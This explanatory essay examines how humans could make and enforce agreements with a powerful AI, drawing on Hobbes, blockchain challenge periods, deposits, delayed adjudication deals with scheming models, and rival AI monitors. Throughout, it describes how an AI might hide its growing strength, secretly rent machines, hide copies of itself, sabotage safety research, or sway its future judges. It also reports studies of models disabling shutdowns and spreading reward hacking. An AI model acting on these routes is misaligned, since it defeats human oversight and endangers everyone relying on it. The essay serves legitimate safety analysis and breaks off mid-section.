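In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes has a "Foole" ask why anyone should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them. The Foole's extreme case is a chance to win a kingdom by unjust violence. Hobbes replies only for cases in which the other side has already performed or some power can compel performance. He leaves aside promises where neither side has any assurance that the other will perform.

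Hobbes first argues that one must judge an act by what the person choosing it could reasonably expect, so a reckless gamble that succeeds was still reckless. He then argues that nobody can survive by their own strength where everyone is a potential enemy, so everyone needs allies. A person who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can find allies only if they misjudge him, and he can't count on that. A rebel also can't reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and winning it would teach others to overthrow him in the same way.

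In the model's terms, Hobbes claims that w is low and S is high. He had good reason to think so about people because, as he observes two chapters earlier, even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. This may not be true of a superintelligence. It could make copies of itself to serve as allies, and they would not shun it for betraying humans. It might reasonably expect to win and then to prevent anyone from following its example.

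In chapter 31 of Leviathan, Hobbes writes that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule by it. His reply to the Foole therefore works for an AI only while it needs human technicians, or other AIs that might turn on it. Patell and Guest make a similar point about states. A damaged reputation hurts a state because others can punish it in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how others deal with it.

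### Promises when power shifts quickly

An AI that needs humans this year may not need them next year. Political scientists have studied this problem between states. James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational governments may go to war because they can't commit to keeping a bargain. In 2006, Robert Powell showed how a large and rapid shift in power can cause such wars even when both sides fully know each other's strength and intentions.

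To adapt the idea to humans and an AI, suppose they divide 100 units of resources in each of two years. A conflict would destroy 20 units in the year it occurs and in any later year, and the winner would keep the rest. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a conflict in the first year and a 90% chance in the second.

If humans try to shut the AI down in the first year, they can expect 90% of 80 units, or 72, in each year. If they wait, the AI can expect 72 units from a conflict in the second year and will accept no less, which leaves humans with at most 28.

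| What humans do | First year | Second year | Total for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight in the first year | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Wait, and receive everything in the first year | 100 | 28 | 128 |
| Wait, but the AI's chance rises only to 30% | 100 | 76 | 176 |

Humans do better by fighting in the first year, although both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain. The AI could offer them everything in the first year and half in the second. Humans would get 150 instead of 144, and the AI would get 50 instead of the 16 it can expect from an early conflict. But in the second year the AI can expect 72 from fighting, so it has no reason to settle for 50. Humans know this, so they refuse the bargain.

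Better records don't solve this problem, because neither side is mistaken about anything. An accurate log of the AI's growing strength would only show humans that they should act soon, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to hide its growth or strike first. Slower growth does help, as the third row shows. If the AI's chance of winning rises only to 30%, it can demand at most 24 units in the second year, and humans gain more by waiting than by fighting.

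Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them, and most of their findings also apply to an AI reassuring humans. A sacrifice made in advance proves little. An AI might give away a cure for cancer to show its good intentions, but an AI planning a takeover would have at least as much reason to do so, since it gains even more from being left alone until it is ready. A penalty that applies only if the AI breaks the agreement is better evidence, but it must be larger than everything the AI could gain by winning, and the AI must be unable to escape it even after it has won.

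Patell and Guest warn that a government may sincerely intend to show restraint, then change its mind or be replaced once dominance is within reach. An AI that retrains itself or builds a successor could change more thoroughly than any government.

They consider it more reassuring, though much harder, to make the forbidden act impossible in advance. For an AI, this might mean building it without the abilities a takeover requires, or so that it reliably refuses to use them. Others would then have to verify that these limits hold and that no secret system lacks them. The limits would also have to apply to every successor the AI helped build, and to any technology it invented that somebody could use for a takeover without its help.

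Humans may not need complete assurance. Patell and Guest note that a worried rival is usually unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the other side will get one, and whether it would use it. A moderately convincing promise may therefore be enough to prevent a pre-emptive attack. If humans think there is a 30% chance that their AI will become strong enough to win and a 30% chance that it would then try, they face a 9% risk by waiting. A promise that halves the second probability reduces this risk to 4.5%, which may still be too high because they could lose everything.

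## Delays, deposits and automatic penalties

Humans would risk less on an AI's promise if its actions took full effect only after an audit. In the earlier example, the AI needed six days to put its copies out of reach, while humans needed fourteen to respond. If suppliers had to wait fifteen days before handing over any rented machines, the panel would rule in time without working any faster. Blockchain engineers have built working systems on this principle.

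### How an optimistic rollup works

A *blockchain* is a shared ledger that many computers keep and update by common rules. Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs programs called *smart contracts*, which can hold money and pay it out under fixed conditions. These programs are expensive to run because many computers repeat every step. An *optimistic rollup* saves money by doing the calculations elsewhere and posting the results to Ethereum, which accepts them without checking.

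Suppose Alice has $100 on a rollup and wants to withdraw it to Ethereum. *Optimistic Rollups*, a guide on Ethereum's website, describes the process:

1. An operator who has put down a deposit processes a batch of transactions, including Alice's withdrawal. The operator publishes the batch on Ethereum, with the root of a Merkle tree of everyone's new balances.
2. A contract on Ethereum records this root provisionally, and a *challenge period* of about seven days begins.
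3. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published data and challenge the root if theirs is different.
4. If no challenge succeeds, the root becomes final and the contract pays Alice.

Suppose the operator has added $1 million to its own balance. A challenger can expose this with a *fraud proof*, which in most large rollups is a dispute in many rounds. If the calculation has 1,048,576 steps, the operator must split it into two halves and commit to a result for each. The challenger picks the half that contains the error, and the operator splits that half again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, such as whether 40 plus 60 is 100. The contract carries out that step and declares the loser, and either side also loses if it misses a deadline.

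If the challenger wins, the contract deletes the false root, and the rollup reverses any later results that relied on it. The operator loses its deposit, part of which goes to the challenger. The contract hasn't paid out the $1 million yet, so nobody has to recover it. Withdrawals have to wait because the rollup can't recover money that has left it, but payments within the rollup can go ahead at once because it can still reverse them.

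Challengers can also cheat by disputing correct results to cause delay. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) notes that rollups therefore impose financial penalties for both false results and false challenges.

### Why the delay is a week

A dispute takes about a day without interference. *Stage 1 update*, from the rollup-monitoring group L2BEAT, explains the other six days of the waiting period. A majority of the computers that add entries to Ethereum could collude to keep the challenger's messages out until time runs out. To stop them, Ethereum's users would have to notice the attack, agree on a new version of the ledger that excludes the colluders, and switch to it. People generally expect this to take about six days, so most of the wait in this largely automatic system is there to let humans organise.

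L2BEAT now accepts a five-day challenge period for rollups at an intermediate stage of development, which need not withstand an attack by a majority. Four of the days allow for network failures, and one allows for attackers who bribe the computers' operators to leave out a challenge, a problem that *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) analyses. According to L2BEAT, a challenger facing an attacker with $100 billion to spend could get a message through within a day by offering a fee of about $14 million.

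A rollup called Arbitrum One had already been using a shorter period, six days and eight hours, by accident. Its designers had counted time in *blocks*, the batches in which Ethereum adds entries, and assumed that a block took 13 seconds when it took 12. An agreement with an AI would need a clock that the AI can't speed up.

On Arbitrum One, a dispute that starts at the last moment can extend the wait to 14 days and hold up everybody's withdrawals. The operator's deposit mainly discourages people from causing needless delays, and Arbitrum's documentation bases its size on the cost of this delay. In October 2024, the rollup held about $3.4 billion, which would earn about $3.3 million in a week at 5% a year. The recommended deposit was 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, or roughly $9 million at the documentation's exchange rate. That is less than 0.3% of the money at risk. Such a small deposit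 can be enough because the delay gives people time to challenge a false result, and a successful challenge stops that result from taking final effect.

### Paying people to check

All this depends on at least one honest person checking every result. If nobody ever cheats, checking costs money and finds nothing, so people stop doing it, and then cheating pays. Arbitrum's documentation acknowledges this problem. The rollup gives checkers no direct reward and relies on people with money in it to protect their own funds. The documentation suggests that later versions might use "attention challenges" to reward checkers.

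*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) shows that rewarding the first successful challenger creates other problems. A cheat who expects to be exposed can have an accomplice file the winning challenge. If the whole deposit goes to the winner, the cheat gets it all back. Destroying half of every forfeited deposit ensures that the cheat loses at least that half.

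Honest challengers may also lose money. Suppose 100 people each spend 1 unit on checking, and one of them, chosen at random, wins the right to pursue the challenge, which costs another 5 units. The reward must be at least 105 units for them to break even on average. If people can instead pay to go first, competing bids use up the reward. Lee and colleagues find that sharing the reward among all valid challengers can protect honest challengers from loss and deter fraud, but the deposit must cover everyone's costs. In this example, the reward would have to be 600 units, because all 100 people would spend 6 units each.

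Humans who had made an agreement with an AI would all benefit from audits of the AI, but each might leave the work to somebody else. They should therefore pay auditors for checking, even when the auditors find no breach, and occasionally plant a false log entry to test whether the auditors notice it.

### Deposits that the system destroys

*Proof-of-stake* blockchains such as Ethereum punish some offences without a hearing. Their *validators*, the computers that propose and approve new blocks, must put down a deposit. If a validator signs two different blocks for the same place in the ledger, anyone can submit the two signatures as evidence. The system then destroys some or all of the deposit, a penalty called *slashing*, without anyone having to establish what the validator's owner intended.

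According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, another guide on Ethereum's website, if a validator with 32 ether breaks the rules, it immediately loses about 0.008 ether and begins a 36-day removal period. On day 18 it pays a further penalty, which is larger if other validators with large deposits broke the rules at around the same time. Validators that coordinate an attack can therefore lose their whole deposits, though an isolated mistake costs little. eth2book.info's *Part 2* adds that the validator can't withdraw its money during the 36 days and keeps paying small penalties as if it had stopped working.

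An agreement could punish an AI in the same way for signing two different roots for the same log, but the secret rental would produce no conflicting signatures. Omissions are also hard to prove. *STAKESURE* (2024) notes that no protocol can identify which validators are responsible for a failure to keep the ledger running, although some can fully attribute offences such as double signing.

When software can't settle a dispute, people can vote on it. *Accord* (2026) describes a system in which jurors put money at risk, and those who vote with the final ruling receive a share of what the others lose. In its example, a client and a software developer disagree about whether the developer finished a job worth about $2,000. Three jurors decide, and the money is released after about four days. *Accord* calls control of the verdict "priced, not impossible", since an attacker can buy enough votes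 or bribe enough jurors. People should therefore use the system only for disputes worth less than the cheaper of these attacks would cost, and a dispute over control of the world's data centres would be worth far more.

### How large a deposit must be

A deposit is a penalty paid in advance, so it must meet the same condition as any other penalty. With G as the gain from a breach and p as the chance that auditors prove it in time, the deposit B must satisfy

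B ≥ (1 − p)G/p

If the gain is 100 and p is 0.8, the deposit must be at least 0.2 × 100/0.8, or 25. At that deposit, a violator has a 20% chance of gaining 100 and an 80% chance of losing 25, so the expected gain is zero.

If humans can't take back the gain, the deposit must be at least G/p, or 125. Delaying the gain until the audit is over can therefore cut the required deposit to a fifth of that in this example.

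A deposit also stops a violator from hiding or spending the money before the penalty is due. But honest parties can't use the money in the meantime, and may lose it by mistake. The risk of mistaken loss matters in services that sell answers from AI models. Customers won't wait for an audit, so these services pay the provider when it delivers an answer, and the deposit is all they can take back. Taking the whole deposit at the first offence avoids the weakness that Shang and colleagues found in small repeated fines, but it ruins an honest provider after a single false alarm.

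They propose three changes:

- auditing a provider more often after suspicious results
- taking a larger share of the deposit from a provider with a bad record
- keeping the deposit within reach for a time after the provider asks to leave

In simulations with a basic fine of 20% of the deposit, a provider that cheated and then left earned about the same as an honest one. The best steady cheating strategy still earned about 3% more than honesty, but raising the basic fine to 30% removed that advantage. The extra audits work only if cheating leaves some statistical trace, such as unusual wording or response times. They would miss a cheaper model that matched the promised one on every measured signal, as Shang and colleagues accept, and a superintelligence would be well placed to build such a model.

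### Violators who have already withdrawn

A deposit deters cheating only while it can still be seized. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022) describes how validators can attack a blockchain after withdrawing their deposits. Suppose a group of validators ran a blockchain in January and withdrew their deposits in March. They still have their January signing keys, which are now nearly worthless to them, so an attacker can buy the keys cheaply and use them to sign an alternative history that begins in January. Newcomers can't tell which history is the original. The conflicting signatures prove the offence, but the deposits can no longer be destroyed as a penalty because they have already been withdrawn.

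Tas and colleagues prove that no proof-of-stake system can guarantee a penalty for attacks on its history without trusting something outside itself. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) proves that these systems remain open to simple attacks of this sort unless they use cryptography that depends on time, such as temporary keys. Validators could erase their old keys, as a logging machine does for forward integrity, but Tas and colleagues object that validators have good reason to keep them in case they become useful later.

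In practice, people the users trust publish records of the correct history at intervals. This is slow, so withdrawals have to be slow too. Tas and colleagues reported withdrawal delays of 13 days for Ethereum, 14 for Avalanche and 21 for blockchains in the Cosmos network. Their own system records hashes of the history on Bitcoin as evidence. In their tests, this cut the delay to less than five hours, at a cost of under $10,000 a year.

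An AI could exploit the same weakness by hiding a copy of itself during an agreement, collecting its deposit when the agreement ends, and then activating the copy. To prevent this, the deposit would have to stay locked for as long as a breach could stay hidden, and there is no obvious limit on how long a copy could stay hidden.

### Handing over power in steps

Humans can also limit what the AI gains from a breach by giving it power gradually. Suppose they promise it 10,000 machines and hand over 1,000 every three months, each time after an audit. If the AI breaks the agreement after the third handover, it has 3,000 machines to misuse and loses the 7,000 still to come. After the ninth, it has 9,000 to misuse and only 1,000 to lose, and after the tenth, humans have nothing left to withhold.

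Lending the machines for three months at a time would avoid this, because the AI would always have the next loan to lose. Humans must then be able to get the machines back. They could test this by regularly switching off some machines and checking that hospitals and other important users still have what they need.

A series of reversible steps can still add up to an irreversible change. Suppose every handover raises the AI's chance of winning outright by 0.3 percentage points, starting from zero, and the AI will try to take over once that chance exceeds 1%. The fourth handover would trigger an attempt, although it is no larger than the first three. Since nobody can measure this chance, humans would need to set a cautious limit on the total handed over and stop there, even if every audit so far had been clean.

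The agreement could also place the AI's earnings in *escrow*, where a third party holds them until auditors, or judges much later, approve their release. Rollup users can already get around a similar delay through a lender, who checks a pending withdrawal, pays the user immediately for a fee, and collects the money a week later. An AI could likewise borrow against its escrowed earnings and get the computing power long before the audit ends, so the agreement would have to limit such loans. Humans could also put something in escrow, which the AI would receive if they broke the agreement.

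### Waiting periods for stronger models

An AI that helps build its successor can gain power faster than any handover schedule allows. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legal limits on the speed of this process in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that a qualified agency be able to extend the wait substantially. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

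Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the postponement helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delay is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project,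 a forecasting group, so they are not independent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment wholly inadequate.

Whether investigators can finish in time matters more for an audit. Two researchers needed three weeks to stress-test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, so 14 days would be too short for a study of that size. Sixty days would leave time for the study and some repairs, but might not be enough to discover that a model was hiding its goals, and nobody knows how long that would take.

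A waiting period also resembles a rollup's challenge period only if an objection can stop what comes next. If the model starts work on its successor on day 15 whatever the investigators have found, they can report a problem but can't act on it. Anthropic's commitment also covers only research to make future models more capable, so the company may use the new model for other work during the wait.

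### What a delay cannot hold back

A rollup can reverse a false result because the result is only an entry in a ledger. If an AI publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus, a later ruling cannot make people forget them. A ruling also cannot undo the theft of secrets, the leak of a model, or an election that the AI has swung. A delay helps with such acts only if it comes before they take effect.

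Deposits fail to deter an AI when the prize is large enough. An AI can't deposit more than it has, and total control might be worth far more to it than that. If it won, it could also recover its deposit. *STAKESURE* makes the same point about blockchains. In the version of the ledger that survives a successful attack, the attackers keep their deposits, so slashing (the confiscation of deposits) punishes only failed attackers. Ethereum's users could respond by moving to a new version of the ledger, but humans couldn't recover data centres and power stations from an AI that way.

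The delay also needs an enforcement mechanism that the AI can't seize. Rollups rely on Ethereum, which runs on thousands of computers that the rollup's operator doesn't control. But L2BEAT points out that many rollups have a security council, a small group of people who can change the rules immediately. A superintelligence could try to deceive or blackmail the council's members. An agreement with an AI could use formally verified software and separately owned power switches, but anyone who could override these in an emergency would be an obvious target.

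A delay also can't stop an act that doesn't need the enforcer's cooperation. It works on a rollup because a false balance is worth nothing until the contract on Ethereum pays out. But secretly rented machines work as soon as the supplier turns them on, so every supplier would have to observe the delay, and it still wouldn't affect machines that the AI built for itself.

### When an audit becomes prior approval

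An act that takes effect only after an audit in practice needs prior approval. The audit happens after the AI decides but before the consequences, so a negative finding prevents them. This is safer than punishing the AI afterwards, but it gives up much of the freedom to act before review that made logs and audits attractive. For example, an AI that had to wait a week before each repair to a power grid would be of little use in a blackout.

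Challenge periods and permits differ in what happens if nobody objects. A withdrawal from a rollup goes ahead after seven days unless somebody proves an error, while a new medicine stays off the market until a regulator approves it. The rollup's rule works because any competent checker can find a false balance by repeating the calculation. Auditors who can't follow a superintelligence's plan may be unable to identify an error even if the plan is dangerous, and the same rule would then let the plan go ahead.

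For the most dangerous acts, humans should therefore require explicit approval and refuse any plan they can't understand. They would have to judge only one proposed act at a time, rather than prove how the AI will behave forever. But they would still have to predict the act's consequences, which is the kind of judgment that after-the-fact audits were supposed to make unnecessary.

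## Later judges and rival AIs as enforcers

Humans who cannot predict what an AI's plan will do could leave the judgment to somebody better equipped. In twenty years, people may have AI systems they trust and tools that reveal what an older AI was trying to do. Rival AIs of similar ability might be able to judge the AI immediately. In either case, present-day humans would not have to understand the whole record, but they would need a judge whom the violator can't overpower or win over.

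### A payment that waits for the verdict

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose *delayed adjudication*, deciding much later whether an AI kept its side of an agreement. They imagine an AI company in 2028 whose current model is a *schemer*, an AI that secretly pursues its own goals and behaves well while misbehaviour would not benefit it. The model is too weak to take over. It mostly does its work, but sometimes sabotages safety research where nobody can easily check. The company never finds out, and nine months later it deploys a stronger model that eventually takes over.

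A deal with the first model might have prevented this. The model would show how it can deceive its developers, stop the sabotage, and report security flaws and any secret signals between its copies. In return, the company would pay for something the model wants:

1. The company gives money to a foundation, whose trustees represent the AI because it can't sign contracts itself.
2. The company trains the model on documents about the deal, so that its other copies know the terms.
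3. The foundation lets the AI spend part of the money once the company has confirmed some of the promised help, and keeps the rest invested in escrow.
4. The foundation makes sure that somebody stores the model's weights and the records of its important conversations and actions.
5. When society is stable and has better tools, investigators examine whether the AI sabotaged its work, held back useful ideas or attacked the company. The rest of the payment depends on what they find.

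Under this arrangement, a tamper-evident log is useful even if nobody today understands its entries, as long as it survives until somebody does. A slow verdict also does less harm than it would with an escaped AI, because the AI is penalized by losing money it hasn't yet received.

### What a weak AI would gain

Stastny and colleagues limit the proposal to AIs with no more than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable model to replace it soon. To get its way later, it would need a successor to take over and either share its goals or reward it for its help. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and even its developers, working openly, failed to give it the goals they wanted.

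Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a deal a later AI has a 30% chance of taking over and, if it does, a 5% chance of sharing the early AI's goals. With the early AI's help, humans can cut the chance of a takeover to 10%. In return, they promise the early AI 2% of all resources if they stay in control. Suppose also that the early AI values every unit of resources equally.

| What the early AI does | Chance that humans keep control | Early AI's expected share | Humans' expected share |
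|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the deal | 70% | 1.5% | 70% |
| Keeps the deal | 90% | 2.3% | 88.2% |
| Breaks the deal and fools the investigators | 70% | 2.9% | 68.6% |
| Breaks the deal and loses the payment | 70% | 1.5% | 70% |

The early AI and humans both gain from an honest deal, at the later AI's expense. The early AI will prefer honesty to secret sabotage only if it expects the investigators to catch sabotage at least 43% of the time. It also gets paid only if humans are still in charge, so it has a reason to help them stay there. Stastny and colleagues call this "equity in a future where humans are in control", and it is why they are hopeful that an AI would keep a deal that nobody can check for years.

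An AI company can't promise 2% of all future resources, because it doesn't own them and can't bind later governments. A donation of a few billion dollars might mean little to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible. The proposal is more realistic for an AI that would be satisfied with a modest amount, such as one that cares about its own well-being or animal welfare.

### Reasons for an AI to refuse

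An impatient AI may not care about a payment twenty years away. If it gives each year 95% of the weight of the year before, it values the payment today at 36% of the full amount. If it gives each year half the weight, it values the payment at about a millionth of the full amount. Humans could pay an impatient AI immediately, but then the later judges would have nothing to withhold.

The AI may also doubt that humans will pay. In the example, it would refuse the deal if it thought the chance of payment was below 56%. Doubling the offer to 4% would lower that threshold to 28%, but Stastny and colleagues warn that an implausibly generous offer might arouse suspicion.

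An AI has good reason to distrust its developers' offers because they control what it sees and remembers. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research points out that developers have a particular incentive to trick an AI into revealing that it is misaligned. If the offer is fake, an AI that confesses may be retrained and receive nothing.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests three policies to make human promises more believable. The first is never to deceive an AI about deals. Researchers could still stage fake opportunities to escape, but they could not make fake offers of payment for a confession.

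The second is an *honesty string*, a fixed sequence of characters that the company includes in a conversation only when everything it tells the AI there is true. The company would filter the string out of customers' messages so that they couldn't misuse it. It could use a digital signature instead, but Finnveden knows of no scheme that a language model could check within its own internal computation. The model would have to use an outside tool, and whoever controls the tool could fake the answer. An AI that runs on human machines would have the same difficulty checking a tamper-evident log of what humans did.

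The third policy is to compensate AIs that end up worse off for helping humans, especially if humans deceived them. An AI unsure whether an offer is genuine could then act as if it were, and expect later investigators to compensate it for any loss. Finnveden expects that, if nothing goes wrong first, millions of trustworthy superintelligences will eventually be available to investigate. Even with incomplete records, they could run the saved model in many realistic situations and estimate how willing it had been to help.

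Public promises would also enter the training data of future AIs, which might realise that so much independent discussion would be hard to fake. But developers sometimes want to test a model with every plausible lie, and Finnveden accepts that they couldn't also communicate credibly with that model. He guesses that they will rarely need to do both.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic have already tried a small deal with Claude 3 Opus. They gave the model a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving its developers, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to raise the objection with Fish, who works on model welfare. The experiment is a useful precedent for keeping promises to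 AIs, but it provides little evidence that payment would persuade an ambitious AI to cooperate. Finnveden adds that the original prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models, so the deal was not entirely honest.

### Promises that nobody can check yet

Humans can check some kinds of help quickly. If the AI reveals a hidden flaw in the company's security, engineers can confirm it the same day. But if it promises to do its best on safety research, they may not know for years whether it did, and nobody can confirm that it has given up on a takeover until it has passed up its last chance to attempt one.

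A late verdict still gives the AI a reason to behave, but it doesn't protect humans who have relied on the AI in the meantime. If the AI plants a subtle mistake in a safety method and the company uses that method on its next model, withholding the payment in 2050 won't repair that model. Humans should therefore buy help they can check soon wherever possible, and continue to guard against the AI as if it had promised nothing.

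Paying for evidence can also encourage the offence. Transformer gives the example of offering $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Paying only for evidence of acts committed before the offer would remove some of this incentive, unless AIs came to expect further offers.

It is also unclear whom a deal binds. One copy of the model may agree to it in a single conversation while thousands of others have no information about it. Training the model on documents about the deal may supply that information, but a model whose goals vary with its instructions might accept the deal in one setting and ignore it in another.

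Later judges could also mistake self-protection for hostility. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses a model in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and the drawbacks of concealment are small enough, all of them hide their ability, including those that share human goals. In that case, proof that an AI hid its ability would not show that it was misaligned. The agreement should specify whether hiding ability counts as a breach.

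### An AI that expects to choose the judge

Judging an AI's conduct later works only if humans or their trusted successors still control the payment when the verdict comes. An AI that expects to win outright expects to face either no trial or judges it has chosen. In the threshold model, no affordable offer can outweigh such a high chance of success.

Stastny and colleagues accept that a powerful AI whose ambitions grow with its resources would ignore the offer and try to take over. Finnveden adds that no company could fairly compensate an AI for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world. He doubts any deal would help much against an AI whose takeover is very likely to succeed, although deals with weaker AIs might help prevent an AI from reaching that position.

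Escrow doesn't solve this problem, because a superintelligence might take its payment without waiting for a verdict. Patell and Guest give a similar warning about governments with powerful AI.

An AI too weak to take over might still influence the verdict. The plan relies on later AI systems to examine the old one, but the old one may have written their software or produced some of their training data, and it could try to use that work to make them overlook its sabotage. Humans could keep it away from all work on its future judges, but those judges would probably descend from the company's later models, so the AI would have to stay out of much of the research humans wanted help with. Humans could also have several companies build judges separately, so that the AI would have to influence more than one line of models.

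### AIs that watch one another

If a trial must take place while the violator can still be stopped, the judge must already be capable enough to understand the violator. The science-fiction writer David Brin argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that only other AIs will be quick enough to catch AIs that cheat or lie. He compares them to rival lawyers and companies, which expose each other's misconduct because they gain from doing so.

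Brin wants AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name. Each would also keep a small identifying core in a specific piece of hardware, because he worries that an AI could fake a purely digital identity. Customers and other AIs could contact this core to check an AI's identity, and refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check. Weaker programs would need a registered AI to vouch for them. An AI that exposed another's misconduct could earn more memory, processing power or physical resources.

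The penalty resembles the one that browser makers impose on certificate authorities, and it works only on an AI that still needs to do business with others. Detection is the more promising part of the proposal. Rival AIs might recognise a dangerous plan that a human auditor would approve, and Brin notes that nobody would have to define every kind of misconduct in advance. If ten rivals each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a plan, there is a 97% chance that at least one will notice it. But if all ten are copies of one model and share its blind spots, the chance may be little better than 30%.

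Equal strength may be hard to maintain. An AI that improves itself faster than the others could become too strong for them to stop, and rewarding informers with extra computing power would make the best ones even stronger. Brin admits he doesn't know whether his proposal will work, though he believes nothing else can.

### Sabotage between governments

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version of this idea in which governments are the enforcers. In a standoff called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), any government that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals have reason to act whether they expect the project to succeed or to go out of control, since either outcome could destroy them.

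Rivals could first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or model weights. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling and power systems of its data centres, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think such projects are hard to protect, because a large underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in. They recommend that governments make clear in advance which acts would provoke which response, and build data centres far from cities.

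This largely avoids the problem that makes penalties for a takeover ineffective, because the rivals act before the project can win. But it replaces after-the-fact punishment with prevention, and it works only if rivals notice the project in time. The rivals also act against a government that is still building a superintelligence. A superintelligence that already existed could run on secretly rented machines, leaving the rivals no clear target.

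In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold doubts that governments can observe enough even of each other's projects. He argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less money and equipment than leading American models. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for anyone to respond, or in one of many laboratories that nobody was watching closely.

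Attacking on a false alarm or waiting too long could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and attacks. If a government waits for better evidence, its rival may win first. Each side knows that the other faces this choice, so each may want to strike first. Spying could add to the tension, because information that reveals a rival's progress could also help a government copy it.

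Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to help governments tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. An AI inspector could examine a data centre's code and report only whether the project obeyed the agreed limits, whereas a human inspector might learn the project's secrets and leak them. This could partly answer Arnold's objection, but he points out that the technology may not be ready in time. Both governments would also have to trust the inspector not to side with the AI it was inspecting.

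### Informers, allies and spoils

AI enforcers might prefer to join the violator and share what it takes. Suppose ten equally strong AIs each own 5% of all resources, and humans own the other half. If the AIs seize that half and divide it equally, each ends up with 10%. An AI that can stop the plot by reporting it would need a reward of at least 5% of all resources to do as well. Humans would have to reward only the first informer, which would take a tenth of what they own.

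With only two AIs, each owning 25%, the reward would have to be 25%, or half of everything humans own. Having more rivals therefore reduces the reward needed to get one to inform on the others, provided their goals differ. Ten copies of one model might not care which copy owns the resources, in which case a reward would not give any of them a reason to inform.

In a conspiracy of ten AIs, each also has reason to fear that the other nine will turn on it once they have defeated humans. This fear gives humans some protection, though AIs that can inspect one another's programs may find it easier to trust each other than human conspirators do. A reward for informing also works only if humans can still stop the plot and deliver the reward.

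Current models sometimes side with each other and sometimes conflict. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process. The researchers are unsure why, but suggest that the models may have learned from human data to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026).

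In an experiment by Anthropic, three Claude agents received incompatible instructions for the same software project without being told about each other. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and attacked with self-replicating malware. Brin (2026) cites this in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* as evidence that AIs need competition under well-defined incentives. The agents didn't collude, but they weren't enforcing a rule either. Brin also acknowledges that AIs may cooperate if they find prey they can share.

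Even without a conspiracy, AI monitors may become less reliable as misaligned AIs spread among them. Mohseni models a population in which aligned AIs leave a share of resources to humans and misaligned AIs keep everything. AIs that keep more resources spread faster, so a misaligned AI has an advantage unless its expected penalty is at least as large as the share that aligned AIs give up.

Suppose aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources to humans and misaligned AIs leave nothing. If monitors catch a misaligned AI 80% of the time and take half its resources, its expected loss is 40%, and misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population and misaligned ones never report anyone, the chance of detection falls as misaligned AIs spread. When they make up half the population, that chance is 40% and the expected loss is 20%, which only cancels what they gain by leaving humans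 nothing. If their share rises above half, they take over.

Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. For a superintelligence, these monitors would probably have to be AIs of a different design, since humans might not keep up. They would also need enough power to stop the superintelligence, and with that much power they might themselves be able to take over. Humans would then need a reason to trust the enforcers, much as they needed one to trust the superintelligence.

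### Cheating that spreads between agents

Monitors may also copy misconduct from the agents they work with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that a correct program would fail, and their instructions forbade writing code specially to pass it. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or stop and report the faulty test.

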